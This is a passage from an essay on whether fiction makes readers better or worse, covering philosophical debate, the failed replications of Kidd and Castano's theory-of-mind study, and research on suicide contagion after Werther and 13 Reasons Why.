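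The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related complaint, that Posner thinks of moral knowledge too narrowly, as a set of statements such as "hypocrisy is noxious". It borrows an answer from the philosopher Noël Carroll, who says that being told the roads in Mumbai are overcrowded is different from reading a vivid description that gives a sense of what the crowding is like. This is a little unfair to Posner, who makes the same distinction. He says that no description of a pain will make anyone feel it, but that a reader of *King Lear* does feel something like what a failing king feels. He denies that this makes the reader better. "Empathy is amoral", he says, because the mind a reader enters may be Macbeth's or even Hitler's, and because understanding trusting and generous people is useful for exploiting them. The last point resembles Landy's objection about gossips and sadists,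 and Nussbaum more or less grants it when she appeals to a good childhood.

Posner answered his critics in *Against Ethical Criticism: Part Two* (1998). In *The Debate between Posner and Nussbaum*, Dong and Yang present it as a further defence of the same position.

### If fiction cannot corrupt, can it improve?

Landy reaches a conclusion close to Posner's without relying on Posner's examples of Germans and professors. He argues that if stories by themselves cannot corrupt a reasonably sensible reader, they cannot improve one either. A decent person who reads the Marquis de Sade does not take up torture. Whatever keeps Sade from corrupting that reader should also keep a vicious reader from being moved by Dickens's pleas for kindness to escaped convicts.

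Some philosophers think readers have a built-in protection, which they call imaginative resistance. Tamar Gendler observed in 2000 that, when an author asks her to, she finds it much easier to imagine a flat earth than to imagine that murder is right. In a standard example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, a story's narrator says that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby, since it was a girl. Readers accept as true in the story that Giselda killed her baby, but not that she was right to, and they conclude that the narrator is appalling.

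Landy doubts that this happens very often. The word "murder" already condemns the act, but audiences of mafia films happily go along with "taking care of" a man whose only offence was talking to the police. In a 1959 film about a mummy, a man who insists that mummies don't exist is strangled, and the audience feels that he should have known better. People enjoy adopting strange values for an hour or two, and Landy thinks this is safe because they give them up afterwards. For example, the mummy film did not increase his respect for people who believe in mummies.

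But he was never likely to. A film about something viewers are less sure of, such as whether torture makes prisoners tell the truth, would be a harder test. Gendler's own explanation of resistance also counts against him. She thinks readers are mostly unwilling, rather than unable, to imagine that murder is right, because they suspect the author wants them to apply the idea to the real world. If she is right, people resist because they sense that a story could change their outlook, so they should worry about the mafia film, which they don't resist.

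The symmetry also depends on what "sensible" means. A sensible student of arithmetic rejects bad proofs and accepts good ones, so rejecting bad proofs doesn't show that the student cannot learn. If sensible readers are those who respond to good reasons, they could be safe from Sade and still learn something from George Eliot. Landy would say that a story offers no reasons, because its author made up the evidence. That is fair if the lesson is a general truth about the world, but a story can draw attention to something readers could have checked in their own lives and never thought to.

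The symmetry faces a different problem if novels train a skill. Noticing more would make Peter, the opponent of sexism who keeps missing it, behave better, but it would make a con man better at deceiving people. Whether novels do more good than harm then depends on how many of their readers are like Peter. Landy cannot object that reading never changes habits of mind, since he thinks it has changed those of his own profession. He complains that literary scholars, after years among beautiful books, start judging ideas by their elegance and power and stop caring whether they are true. They picked up this habit through long practice, not because any single text persuaded them, and Nussbaum thinks readers acquire moral attention in the same way.

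### Currie, and tears that cost nothing

The philosopher Gregory Currie, who co-wrote the 2024 study whose definition of fiction appeared earlier, made a longer sceptical case in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). He accepts that people sometimes learn from fiction, but complains that admirers of literature make causal claims and seldom see that these need evidence. Booth, for instance, wrote that everyone who has read a lot of stories with intense engagement "knows" that they influence behaviour.

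Currie thinks readers' confidence that they have learned from fiction is unreliable, because some of what they take for learning is a kind of pretence. Tolstoy opens *Anna Karenina* by saying that all happy families are alike. Readers who go along with the narrator may feel they have learned something about families, even though they haven't checked the claim and it may well be false. Currie also believes that people overrate authors' psychological and moral insight. A novel can win prizes without anyone checking whether real people behave as its characters do. For Nussbaum's theory, this means that readers' sense of having become more perceptive is poor evidence that they have.

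Posner also considers empathy hard to acquire and not always morally useful. He raises the danger of moral self-licensing, in which people who have just done something good feel free to behave worse. The psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported an early example in 2001. Participants who had the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were afterwards more willing to say that a job in a male-dominated industry would suit a man better. Later reviews of this research found signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the effect is probably smaller than it first seemed. The worry about fiction is that pitying a character might also feel like a good deed, and so have the same effect.

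Rousseau suspected as much in 1758. Landy quotes his description of a man who weeps over imaginary sufferings at the theatre, congratulates himself on his noble soul and feels that he has done all that virtue requires of him. Landy concludes that literature does the most harm to people who believe it improves them. He also quotes Diderot, who had often sat beside wicked men who were deeply indignant at actions they would have committed in the same situation. These men judged the stage villain correctly but didn't recognise themselves in him, so in their case the play had only given them practice in using moral vocabulary.

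Monin and Miller's participants had done something in front of an experimenter. Someone who cries over a novel at home has given up nothing and impressed nobody, and so may not feel entitled to any credit. An experiment could settle this by comparing how much people give to a stranger in need after weeping over a novel with how much they give after reading a railway timetable. If Rousseau is right, those who wept should give less. Nussbaum would expect them to give more, provided they had been brought up to care.

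## The Kidd and Castano experiment on fiction and theory of mind, and its replications

Nussbaum and Posner argued about how novels affect readers, but neither measured the effects. In 2013 the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in *Science* that they had tested nearly 700 readers and found that reading a short piece of literary fiction improved theory of mind. Fradera (2016), in *Three labs just failed to replicate the finding that a quick read*, recalls that some people took this as a reason to read a little of a book before a date. Kidd and Castano did not test morals, but if novels train readers to notice Miss Bates's blush, they should at least make them better at interpreting faces.

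### Five experiments

Kidd and Castano think literary fiction exercises theory of mind because its characters are hard to understand, so readers have to infer what each one wants or feels. They argue that popular fiction has more predictable characters and so requires less inference. They had no measure of literary quality, so they relied mainly on the judgement of prize juries. *A point to reading*, Science in the Classroom's annotated student edition of the paper, gives the details.

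In the first experiment, 86 people read either a literary story (by Chekhov, Don DeLillo or Lydia Davis) or a magazine article (about potatoes, bamboo or a common bird). In the second, 114 people read an excerpt from a National Book Award finalist, an excerpt from a bestseller such as *Gone Girl*, or nothing. The third and fourth, with 69 and 72 people, compared stories from a 2012 prize collection with stories from an anthology of popular fiction. The fifth made the same comparison with 356 people and added a group that read nothing.

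Participants then took tests of theory of mind, chiefly the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which has 36 questions. Literary readers did better in all four experiments that used it. In the last three experiments combined, they averaged 26.1 correct answers, against 24.5 for readers of popular fiction. They also made fewer mistakes in the second experiment, which used photographs of whole faces. Tests of inferring people's beliefs rather than their feelings gave less consistent results. A task about false beliefs showed no effect. In the largest experiment, literary readers did better only on the easier questions of a cartoon task, getting 98% right against 96% for readers of popular fiction. Kidd and Castano called their findings preliminary and claimed only a short-term effect.

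The statistics gave some cause for doubt. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the texts made no difference, and psychologists usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. If an effect is real, most significant results should fall well below 0.05. Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*, checked the four comparisons of literary with popular fiction. The test statistics they list correspond to p-values of about 0.058, 0.048, 0.040 and 0.014. They judged this inadequate evidence. Four values are too few to settle much, however, and they went on to repeat the largest experiment.

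The choice of texts is a separate problem. Language Log's *"Literary" vs. "popular" fiction again* objects that a handful of texts picked by the experimenters cannot represent whole categories of writing. Testing more readers does not help, because they all read the same few stories. The popular stories in the fifth experiment were written in the first half of the twentieth century by Mary Roberts Rinehart, Dashiell Hammett and Robert Heinlein, while the literary ones came from a recent collection. A difference between the groups could therefore reflect the age of the stories as much as their literary quality.

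### What the Eyes Test asks

The Eyes Test, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published in its present form in 2001, has 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes. Each comes with four words, and the participant chooses the one that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. For one photograph, the choices are "irritated", "comforting", "bored" and "playful", and "playful" is correct. Someone who guessed every time would get about nine right. People with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism score lower on average, which is some evidence that the test measures theory of mind.

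Van Kuijk and colleagues list several reasons for doubt. Other researchers have found that the test often has poor internal consistency, so a person who does well on some of the photographs may not do well on the rest. Scores have also been found to depend heavily on vocabulary, because a participant who doesn't know a word cannot match it to a face. Van Kuijk and colleagues speculate that literary stories might raise scores just by making people pay closer attention to the meanings of words.

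Even a test without these faults would measure only a small part of moral perception. People taking the Eyes Test know where to look and what to look for, and they choose from four answers. Emma had none of this help on Box Hill. Landy's sadist could also get full marks, because the test doesn't measure whether people care about the feelings they identify.

### Repeating the experiment

In *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (2016), Panero, Weisberg and colleagues from three research groups tried to replicate the result with 792 people, randomly assigned to read literary fiction, popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. Literary fiction gave no significant advantage over any of the other conditions on the Eyes Test. People who recognised more authors' names, a rough measure of lifetime reading, did score higher.

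Kidd and Castano objected that random assignment had failed, and that the researchers should have excluded people who had not read the texts or had skipped the author test. Panero and colleagues (2017) replied in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves* that even Kidd and Castano's reanalysis did not reproduce the original pattern. According to van Kuijk and colleagues, the reanalysis did find that readers of literary fiction scored significantly higher than readers of popular fiction. Both statements can be true, because in the original pattern readers of literary fiction also outscored people who read nonfiction or nothing.

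Excluding people who didn't read can undo the random assignment, even though a story cannot affect someone who skipped it. Suppose literary stories are harder to read and impatient people skip more of them. Removing those people leaves the literary group with a larger share of patient people, who might have done better on the Eyes Test whatever they had read. The group assigned no reading cannot lose anyone in this way.

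In *Does a single session of reading literary fiction prime enhanced mentalising performance?*, Samur, Tops and Koole (2017) reported four more experiments with 1,006 people. They used the original literary texts and, like the original study, recruited participants through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They preregistered the last experiment, putting their plan on record before collecting data. None of the four showed a significant benefit from literary fiction, and in the second, nonfiction readers scored slightly higher. The Eyes Test did detect differences between people, since lifetime reading predicted scores in this study too.

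The Social Sciences Replication Project repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times the original size on average. It reported in 2018 that 13 had replicated, but Kidd and Castano's had not. FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in a public register of replications, records that the team did not find the effect at first, or after collecting more data.

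Van Kuijk and colleagues got different results from the same data depending on which participants they excluded. Their first report, published in Dutch in 2015, found no effect. Zwaan (2018), one of the team, explains in *a replication with wrinkle* that while preparing the English version, they noticed that their reading-time rule was stricter than Kidd and Castano's. They had excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any page, whereas Kidd and Castano had excluded people who averaged less than 30 seconds a page. With the looser rule, which left 393 people, readers of literary fiction scored about 1.5 points higher than readers of popular fiction. Zwaan found this baffling because the looser rule keeps more people who skimmed, which should make an effect of reading harder to detect.

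A possible explanation is that the popular stories were longer, averaging about 6,800 words against 4,700, so people had more pages on which to get bored. The looser rule would then keep more careless participants in the popular group, and careless people probably also do worse on the Eyes Test. This would fit the finding that the popular group spent less time per page under the looser rule, while under the stricter rule van Kuijk and colleagues found no difference in reading time or scores. The advantage remained when they adjusted for average reading time, but someone could skip a page and still have a normal average. Participants had also chosen which of six identically described tasks to do, so they were not randomly assigned to groups.

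Neither rule was very demanding. A page had about 1,200 words, so someone who spent 30 seconds on one was reading 2,400 words a minute, roughly ten times normal speed. Zwaan says questions about the stories' content would have been a better check.

Van Kuijk and colleagues compared literary with popular fiction and listed their result alongside the earlier ones. The interval in the last column is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with each set of data.

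| Study | Literary readers | Popular readers | Literary advantage (points out of 36) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd and Castano (2013), experiments 3 to 5 | 225 | 183 | 1.63 | 0.75 to 2.51 |
| Panero and colleagues | 342 | 152 | 0.19 | −0.99 to 1.37 |
| Samur and colleagues, experiments 2 to 4 | 218 | 222 | −0.10 | −0.98 to 0.78 |
| Van Kuijk and colleagues | 176 | 217 | 1.36 | 0.50 to 2.22 |

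Combining the studies gives an advantage of 0.79 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 1.66, so the true difference could be zero. Their results also vary more than chance would normally produce.

In *Reading literary fiction and theory of mind* (2019), Kidd and Castano repeated the work themselves in three preregistered experiments, one of which succeeded. They call the two failures "uninformative" because the results did not rule out an effect large enough for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it.

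In the first of the three, literary readers averaged 25.4 on the Eyes Test and popular readers 25.1, according to the supplement, *Reading Literary Fiction and ToM*. Among people who recognised many authors, however, literary readers scored 27.7 and popular readers 26.2. Among people who recognised few, literary readers scored 23.2 and those who had read nothing scored 25.3, though this last figure is unreliable because random assignment to the no-reading group had failed. If the pattern were real, literary stories would help people who already read a lot, but would not help everyone else and might even lower their scores. That would count against Nussbaum's plan to educate citizens with difficult novels and support Maitzen's worry that many readers cannot keep up with Henry James.

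These experiments also measured how much weight people give to someone's intentions, relative to the outcome, when making moral judgements. Literary readers gave intentions more weight in one experiment and less in another, and in the third there was no significant difference. Even a consistent result would have been hard to interpret. Emma did not mean to wound Miss Bates, for example, so a reader who gives more weight to intentions might judge her less harshly than Mr Knightley does.

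FORRT counts six replications, of which four failed, one was mixed and one succeeded. But the success and one of the failures come from van Kuijk's two analyses of the same participants. The remaining evidence is mostly negative, and is strong evidence against an effect as large as the one reported in *Science*.

### How small an effect, and how many readers

Researchers often report a result like this as an effect size, g, which is the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. In Kidd and Castano's last three experiments, g was about 0.36 on the Eyes Test.

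Dodell-Feder and Tamir's 2017 meta-analysis, *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition*, combined 14 studies that had randomly assigned people to read fiction, nonfiction or nothing, and found an effect size (g) of 0.15 to 0.16 for fiction. They had asked other researchers for unpublished results, and saw no sign that missing studies had inflated the figure. Wimmer and colleagues later ran a preregistered meta-analysis of 70 experiments and found a g of 0.14, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.21. The benefit was significant only for empathy and theory of mind. It was smaller when the comparison group had read nonfiction than when it had read nothing, so some of it may come from reading in general rather than from fiction in particular.

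If scores are normally distributed, a random fiction reader has a Φ(g/√2) chance of outscoring a random person from the other group, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For g = 0.14 this is about 54%, compared with 50% if fiction had no effect. On the Eyes Test, where the standard deviation is roughly 4.5 points, the gain would be about two-thirds of a question.

Detecting an effect this small takes far more people than most of these experiments had. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance error) is about √(2/*n*) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a study needs a true effect about 2.8 times that size. Rearranged, this gives

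*n* = 2 × (2.8/*g*)²

Reliably detecting an effect of g = 0.14 requires 800 people per group. Panero and colleagues had groups of 342 and 152, enough to detect a g of about 0.27. Samur's combined data were enough to detect a g of about 0.25 between literary and popular fiction. Neither team could reliably have found an effect of 0.14, so their failures to find one do not contradict the meta-analyses.

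By the same calculation, Kidd and Castano's third experiment, with 69 people, had less than a one in ten chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. To reach significance, it needed a difference of about 0.48, more than three times as large. When a small experiment finds a significant result for a small effect, it nearly always overestimates the effect's size.

The meta-analyses provide no evidence for Kidd and Castano's more distinctive claim that literary fiction improves theory of mind more than popular fiction does. Dodell-Feder and Tamir left out that comparison because researchers could not agree on where the boundary between the two lay, and Wimmer and colleagues largely followed their criteria.

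A newer review, Chang's *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (2026), gives a higher estimate. It combined 12 studies and found a g of 0.23 for all outcomes, and 0.27 for experiments on theory of mind and related skills. There are good reasons to prefer the lower figures. Chang did not preregister the review and excluded unpublished work. No entry in its table of studies matches Panero's 792 people, van Kuijk's 393 or the Social Sciences Replication Project, so it appears to leave out large failed replications, which would tend to inflate its estimate. The entry that seems to be Samur's lists 160 people, the number recruited for the first of four experiments. The review also contains a statistical error. It reports a correlation of 0.20 between reading and theory of mind, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.36 and a z-score of 4.75, but that interval implies a z-score of about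 2.3.

### One story and a lifetime of reading

Nussbaum claimed that novels train people, and twenty minutes of training is unlikely to make much difference to an adult who has been interpreting faces since infancy. An experiment this short can at most show priming, a temporary boost to an ability that people already have. A story about complicated characters may prompt readers to think about minds, but the effect could fade within hours. Years of reading could make a real difference even if a single story produced no such boost, so the failed replications do not refute Nussbaum.

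The evidence on long-term reading is correlational. Researchers usually measure lifetime reading with the Author Recognition Test, in which people tick the names of real authors on a list where half the names are invented. They lose a point for each invented name they tick, to discourage guessing. Across 114 studies, Wimmer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between reading fiction and cognitive abilities of all kinds, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people in those abilities. The correlation was stronger for fiction than for nonfiction, as Nussbaum would hope. However, it was strongest for verbal abilities, followed by general cognitive abilities, then empathy and theory of mind.

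That order suggests that fiction may not improve theory of mind at all. People with good verbal skills probably enjoy novels more and so read more of them, and they also know more of the words in the Eyes Test. Alternatively, people who are curious about others may be drawn to novels. Panero and colleagues thought the most plausible explanations were this attraction to novels, a gradual benefit from a lifetime of reading, or both, and added that verbal ability might play a part. A correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to decades of reading fiction.

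Some researchers have tried something in between. Pino and Mazza (2016), in *The Use of "Literary Fiction" to Promote Mentalizing Ability*, had 214 people read a whole book of literary fiction, nonfiction or science fiction and tested them before and after. Chang lists this study among those where literary fiction improved theory of mind. In *Reading about minds*, children aged seven to nine at German after-school centres took part in eight 90-minute sessions of reading together. They became better at naming feelings and at recognising hidden ones. This is closer to training, but reading together usually involves an adult who asks questions, and those questions may account for much of the improvement. A comparison with children who read the same books alone would help show how much.

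### Helping and prejudice

Very few experiments have checked whether reading fiction makes people behave better, and a higher score on a test of theory of mind does not itself make anyone kinder. Of the 53 results that Dodell-Feder and Tamir combined, only one came from a measure of prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits someone else. Without more such measures, nobody can test Currie's worry that sympathy for characters might replace helping real people.

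The psychologist Dan Johnson published a well-known study in 2012. After participants had read a short story, the experimenter dropped some pens, apparently by accident. Those who had been more absorbed in the story were more likely to help pick them up. This measure is much closer to moral perception than the Eyes Test, because nobody told the participants that anything was being tested or that somebody needed help. But everyone had read the story, so the study compared absorbed readers with less absorbed ones. People who become absorbed in stories about others may be more helpful to begin with.

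Johnson and colleagues also published a study of prejudice in 2014. Some participants read a long excerpt from a novel about a Muslim woman in New York, and others read a short synopsis of the same scene without the dialogue and inner monologue. Those who read the excerpt were less inclined to sort faces of ambiguous race into sharply separate categories. This is a rare experimental test of something like Nussbaum's claim that a paraphrase loses what matters in a novel, and the result favours her claim. The support is weak, though, because the excerpt was also several times longer than the synopsis, and sorting faces is very different from treating a neighbour fairly.

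Loris Vezzali and colleagues (2015) had small groups of Italian schoolchildren read and discuss passages from *Harry Potter* with a researcher over six weeks. Some groups read passages about prejudice, such as the scene where a classmate insults Hermione because her parents are not wizards, and others read neutral ones. Attitudes to immigrants improved among children who had read about prejudice, but only if they identified with Harry. The study included just 34 children, so dividing them by how much they identified with him left very small groups. As in the German study, the children also discussed the reading with an adult.

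These children seem to have applied a lesson about wizards to immigrants, which is more than repeating a judgment about Hermione. But they reported their attitudes when a researcher asked, and their answers don't show whether they would notice an insult to an immigrant classmate in the playground, which is what matters for moral perception.

The philosophers Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend replied to this kind of research in 2022. Wimmer and colleagues, who include Friend, summarise their argument: the experiments are evidence that fiction can reduce prejudice, but they do not rule out that it also increases it. The researchers had chosen stories they expected to reduce prejudice. Posner made the same complaint about skewed samples, and it has more force against an experiment than against Nussbaum, who never claimed to speak about fiction in general. Goffin and Friend go further and argue that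 fiction is more likely to worsen people's biases than to improve them.

Nobody has measured that balance. Doing so would require experiments with the books and films people actually choose, including those with lazy stereotypes. But there is good evidence that readers learn things from fiction that they shouldn't. Wimmer and colleagues cite several experiments in which people picked up false information from stories even though they knew that fiction writers do not reliably stick to the truth. Landy trusted sensible readers not to keep a story's strange values after finishing it, but they evidently do sometimes keep its false information, and a stereotype is partly a false belief about a group of people.

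## Werther and 13 Reasons Why: whether people imitate fictional conduct

In Book 3 of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that the young guardians of his ideal city may act the parts of brave and self-controlled people, but not of cowards or madmen. He argues that imitation begun in childhood settles into habits of body, voice and thought. Greek boys learned Homer by reciting it aloud, so they played the characters in the poems they studied. In Book 10, Socrates extends the worry to audiences, saying that someone who enjoys weeping along with a tragic hero will find it harder to restrain his grief over his own misfortunes.

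The best-known research on whether people imitate stories is about suicide, largely because governments count suicides, while nobody keeps monthly figures on cowardice or kindness.

### The record on Werther

Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) is about a young man who loves a woman promised to someone else and ends his life. It was a bestseller across Europe. Readers reportedly copied Werther's blue coat and yellow waistcoat, and many people feared that readers would also copy his death. Thorson (1998) recounts in *Självmordsepidemi efter ”den unge Werther”?* that Leipzig and Copenhagen banned the book, and that a priest in Milan bought up every available copy to protect his parishioners. Goethe later wrote that some of his friends had tried to turn the story into reality, and that the general public had followed them.

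Few deaths in imitation of Werther's are well documented. The best-documented is that of Christel von Lassberg, who died in January 1778 in Weimar, where Goethe was living, reportedly with a copy of the novel on her. Keyword searches of digitised German, Austrian and Swiss newspapers turn up more than 7,000 articles, but only 12 describe a particular death in imitation of Werther's, and one of those deaths happened as late as 1903. Usually the evidence is that the book lay near the body or that a note mentioned it. The novel was so popular that many young people who died for other reasons would have had a copy in their rooms. A note that names the book is better evidence, though it doesn't show that the writer would otherwise have lived.

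Newspapers wrote far more about the supposed suicide epidemic than about individual cases, and critics who disliked novels had a motive to exaggerate it. But one newspaper said in 1777 that it was withholding further cases to spare the families, so a lack of reports is not strong evidence that there were few suicides. There are no reliable national figures for the period. Although Thorson quotes a Stockholm medical officer's rule that one case is no case, two are one too many and three are an epidemic, he concludes that the feared epidemic does not seem to have happened.

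### Phillips and the newspapers

The sociologist David Phillips named the "Werther effect" two centuries later, in a study of newspaper reports rather than novels. In *The influence of suggestion on suicide*, Phillips (1974) checked whether more Americans than expected died by suicide after the *New York Times* reported a suicide on its front page between 1947 and 1967. He calculated the expected number by averaging the same month in the year before and the year after. For example, a Ku Klux Klan leader died by suicide in November 1965 after newspapers revealed that he was of Jewish descent. There were 1,639 suicides in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966, so Phillips expected 1,652 in November 1965, but there were 1,710.

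Suicides were above the expected number after 26 stories and below it after 7. If the stories had no effect, a split at least that lopsided in this direction would occur less than once in a thousand times. Other findings suggested imitation too. Suicides did not rise in the month before a story, they rose more when a popular New York tabloid kept the story on its front page for more days, and stories that only American papers carried had more effect in the United States than in Britain. Phillips also considered whether grief explained the rise, but he found no reliable rise after the deaths of presidents, whom far more people mourned.

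Averaging the neighbouring years accounts for the season and a steady trend, but not for a bad year in between. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984) extended the data to 1977 and found the same pattern, but warned that prominent people may be more likely to die by suicide during economic downturns, when everyone else is too. Later research on news has mostly supported Phillips. A meta-analysis cited in *The Impact of a Widely Publicized Celebrity Suicide* (2022) found that suicide rates rose by 8 to 18% after celebrity suicides.

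These results do not automatically apply to fiction. A news story reports the suicide of a real person, perhaps one the reader admired, while readers of a novel know that the author made up the death. The evidence on fiction is also much less consistent. In 2018 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson reviewed it and found no support for suicide contagion from fictional media, a conclusion that other researchers considered too strong.

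Some cases of apparent imitation are hard to dismiss. After the British hospital drama *Casualty* showed a character harming himself, hospitals saw 17% more patients with similar injuries the following week, and 20% of patients said the programme had influenced them. A German television series, *Death of a Student*, was a better test because the broadcaster showed it twice, in 1981 and 1982, and some other event was less likely to coincide with both broadcasts. Researchers reported a rise in similar deaths each time, mainly among young men close to the character's age.

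### 13 Reasons Why

On 31 March 2017 Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, adapted from a novel by Jay Asher. Hannah Baker, a 17-year-old, has died by suicide and left tapes explaining how various people at her school contributed to it. The series showed her death in detail because its creators believed that seeing how terrible it was would deter viewers from suicide. Suicide-prevention organisations had long advised against such scenes and feared that this one would encourage suicide instead.

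Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, examined monthly deaths in the United States from 2013 to 2017. Among people aged 10 to 17, the suicide rate in April 2017 was 28.9% higher than the earlier trend and the season would predict. They estimated 195 additional deaths by the end of the year. The rate did not rise significantly among adults, and homicides, which they used as a check for other social causes, did not change. They had expected girls to be most affected, but the rise was significant only among boys.

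In *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (2019), Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues used records going back to 1999 to study suicides among people aged 10 to 19. They estimated 94 additional deaths, a rise of 13%, from April to June 2017, when people were discussing the series on social media. This time the rise was significant for both sexes. It was proportionally larger for girls (22%, against 12% for boys), though the margins of error overlapped a good deal.

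All these figures depend on an estimate of how many young people would have died by suicide if Netflix had not released the series. Before the release, an average of about 116 people aged 10 to 17 died by suicide each month, and afterwards about 150. Compared with the earlier average, there were roughly 300 extra deaths in nine months, but the rate had already been rising for years. Bridge and colleagues' forecast allowed for this rise and implied about 128 deaths a month, which gave their estimate of 195 extra deaths. If the rise was speeding up, their forecast was still too low and some of the 195 would have died anyway.

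Bridge and colleagues' range of 168 to 222 extra deaths makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The range equals 195 ± 1.96 × √195, the chance variation in a count of 195. But 195 is the difference between about 1,346 actual deaths and a forecast. Chance would make a count of 1,346 vary by about 72 in either direction, and the forecast could also be wrong.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, analysed the same deaths but allowed the trend for boys to curve upwards. Like Bridge, he found a high rate among boys in April, but it was just as high in March, when the series was available only on the last day of the month. He found no effect among boys over the three months after the release. Girls showed a small rise in April that was not statistically significant. Romer considered this a more plausible sign of contagion than the rise among boys, because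 it came after the release and the character who kills herself is a girl.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues defended their results in *Formal Comment* (2020), pointing out that Netflix had been showing trailers throughout March, that a boy in the series also attempts suicide, and that Romer had confirmed their April result. Romer replied in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020) that Google searches about suicide had not noticeably increased until 6 April. He also thought it far-fetched that a trailer could do as much harm as the series. He seems right about the trailers, since thirteen hours of drama would presumably add to the effect of an advertisement.

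His method has the opposite weakness to Bridge's. He fitted the trend to all 60 months, including the nine after the release. If the series had caused a lasting rise, his fitted trend would have risen too, and he would have counted part of the effect as part of the trend.

Romer later obtained weekly figures for 2013 to 2018. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial '13 Reasons Why' findings*, he found that adolescent suicides rise every spring and drop during the summer holidays, and that the apparent effect of the series disappeared once he allowed for this. The two earlier teams had also adjusted for the season, so the disagreement is about how to adjust, and data from one unusual spring cannot settle it. In AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019), Netflix objected that suicides among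 girls had also jumped in November 2016 and March 2017, before the release.

Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, reviewed 27 studies of *13 Reasons Why* and concluded that nobody had established a causal relationship. One of the studies found 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30 in Ontario. But the rise was about the same for people in their twenties as for teenagers, whereas in the United States only teenagers seemed to be affected. None of the national studies could show whether the people who died had watched the series. The series may have had a modest effect on some teenagers, but the figure of 195 deaths deserves little confidence.

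*13 Reasons Why* may have done some viewers good. In a survey of more than 21,000 people who had liked the series on Facebook, 90% of the adolescents who had bullied others said they did so less after watching. Among people who already had suicidal thoughts, 59% reported fewer afterwards and 16.5% reported more. But fans are not typical viewers, and those who said they bullied less could have learned from the series what to say about bullying without changing how they behaved. Reports from their classmates would be stronger evidence.

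### Stories of people who cope

In Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, the bird-catcher Papageno despairs of finding his beloved and prepares to end his life. Three child-spirits stop him and remind him of another way to find her, which works. In 2010 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues named the Papageno effect after him in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*. They analysed nearly 500 Austrian press reports and found that suicides tended to fall after articles about people who had considered suicide but had not acted on it. Like Phillips's study, theirs examined news and could not prove cause and effect.

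Stories about coping are easier to test than stories about suicide, because researchers can ethically assign people to see them. Braun, Till and colleagues randomly assigned 299 people aged 14 to 19 to watch either a video about a teenager who overcomes suicidal thoughts by getting help or an unrelated video (*Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, 2021). They measured suicidal thoughts before the video, immediately after it and four weeks later. Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues ran a similar trial with 172 adult psychiatric patients, using articles instead of videos (*Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, 2021). Niederkrotenthaler and others pooled trials of this kind in 2022 and found a small average reduction in suicidal thoughts among people who were already vulnerable.

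These trials cannot show that such stories prevent deaths. Even at the high rate of April 2017, there was about one suicide a month for every 175,000 Americans aged 10 to 17, so a trial would need millions of participants. Most of the stories tested were true accounts or educational material, and feature films have had less testing. In a small randomised experiment published in 2015, Benedikt Till and colleagues reported that a film ending in the main character's suicide increased suicidal thoughts mainly among viewers who had scored high on them beforehand.

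Romer and colleagues surveyed people aged 18 to 29 before and after the second season of *13 Reasons Why*. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, those who watched all of it became less suicidal and more willing to help someone in distress, while those who gave up partway were especially likely to get worse. The ending may have helped the people who reached it, or people who were already getting worse may have stopped because they found the series unbearable. Because viewers chose when to stop, the survey cannot show which explanation is right.

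### What makes imitation more likely

Researchers on both sides expect people to imitate characters who resemble them, especially in age and sex. The evidence for age is fairly good and includes the findings on the German series. The evidence for sex is weaker, and researchers can too easily adjust the idea to fit the results. Bridge and colleagues predicted a larger effect on girls because Hannah is a girl, and when they found an effect only in boys, they pointed to a less prominent male character. In a series with a large cast, almost any group of viewers will have somebody to resemble. A better test is to ask viewers whether they identify with a character. In one American study of 87 young people who came to an emergency department with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, about half had seen the series. Half of those who had seen it thought it had increased their risk, and those who identified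 with Hannah were more likely to think so. But they were judging the cause of their own distress in the middle of a crisis and could have been wrong.

How a story presents suicide probably matters too. Media guidelines warn against presenting it as the result of a single cause or as a way of getting something. Hannah's tapes do get her something, because after her death her classmates have to listen to her and feel guilty. A viewer might think her death a terrible waste and still learn from the plot that it made people pay attention. Landy's claim that fiction cannot corrupt a sensible reader does not cover this danger, because he was thinking of readers who adopt a story's values, and this viewer's values have not changed. The show's creators seem to have made a similar mistake when they relied on the horror of the suicide scene to deter people. Netflix removed the scene in 2019.

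The outcome is the easiest of these to change. Within weeks of *Werther*'s publication, the critic Gotthold Lessing wanted Goethe to rewrite the ending, and the trials of stories about coping give his view some support. But those trials compared the stories with unrelated material. To isolate the ending's effect, researchers would have to show people the same film with two different endings, and it would be hard to justify showing vulnerable viewers the version expected to do harm.

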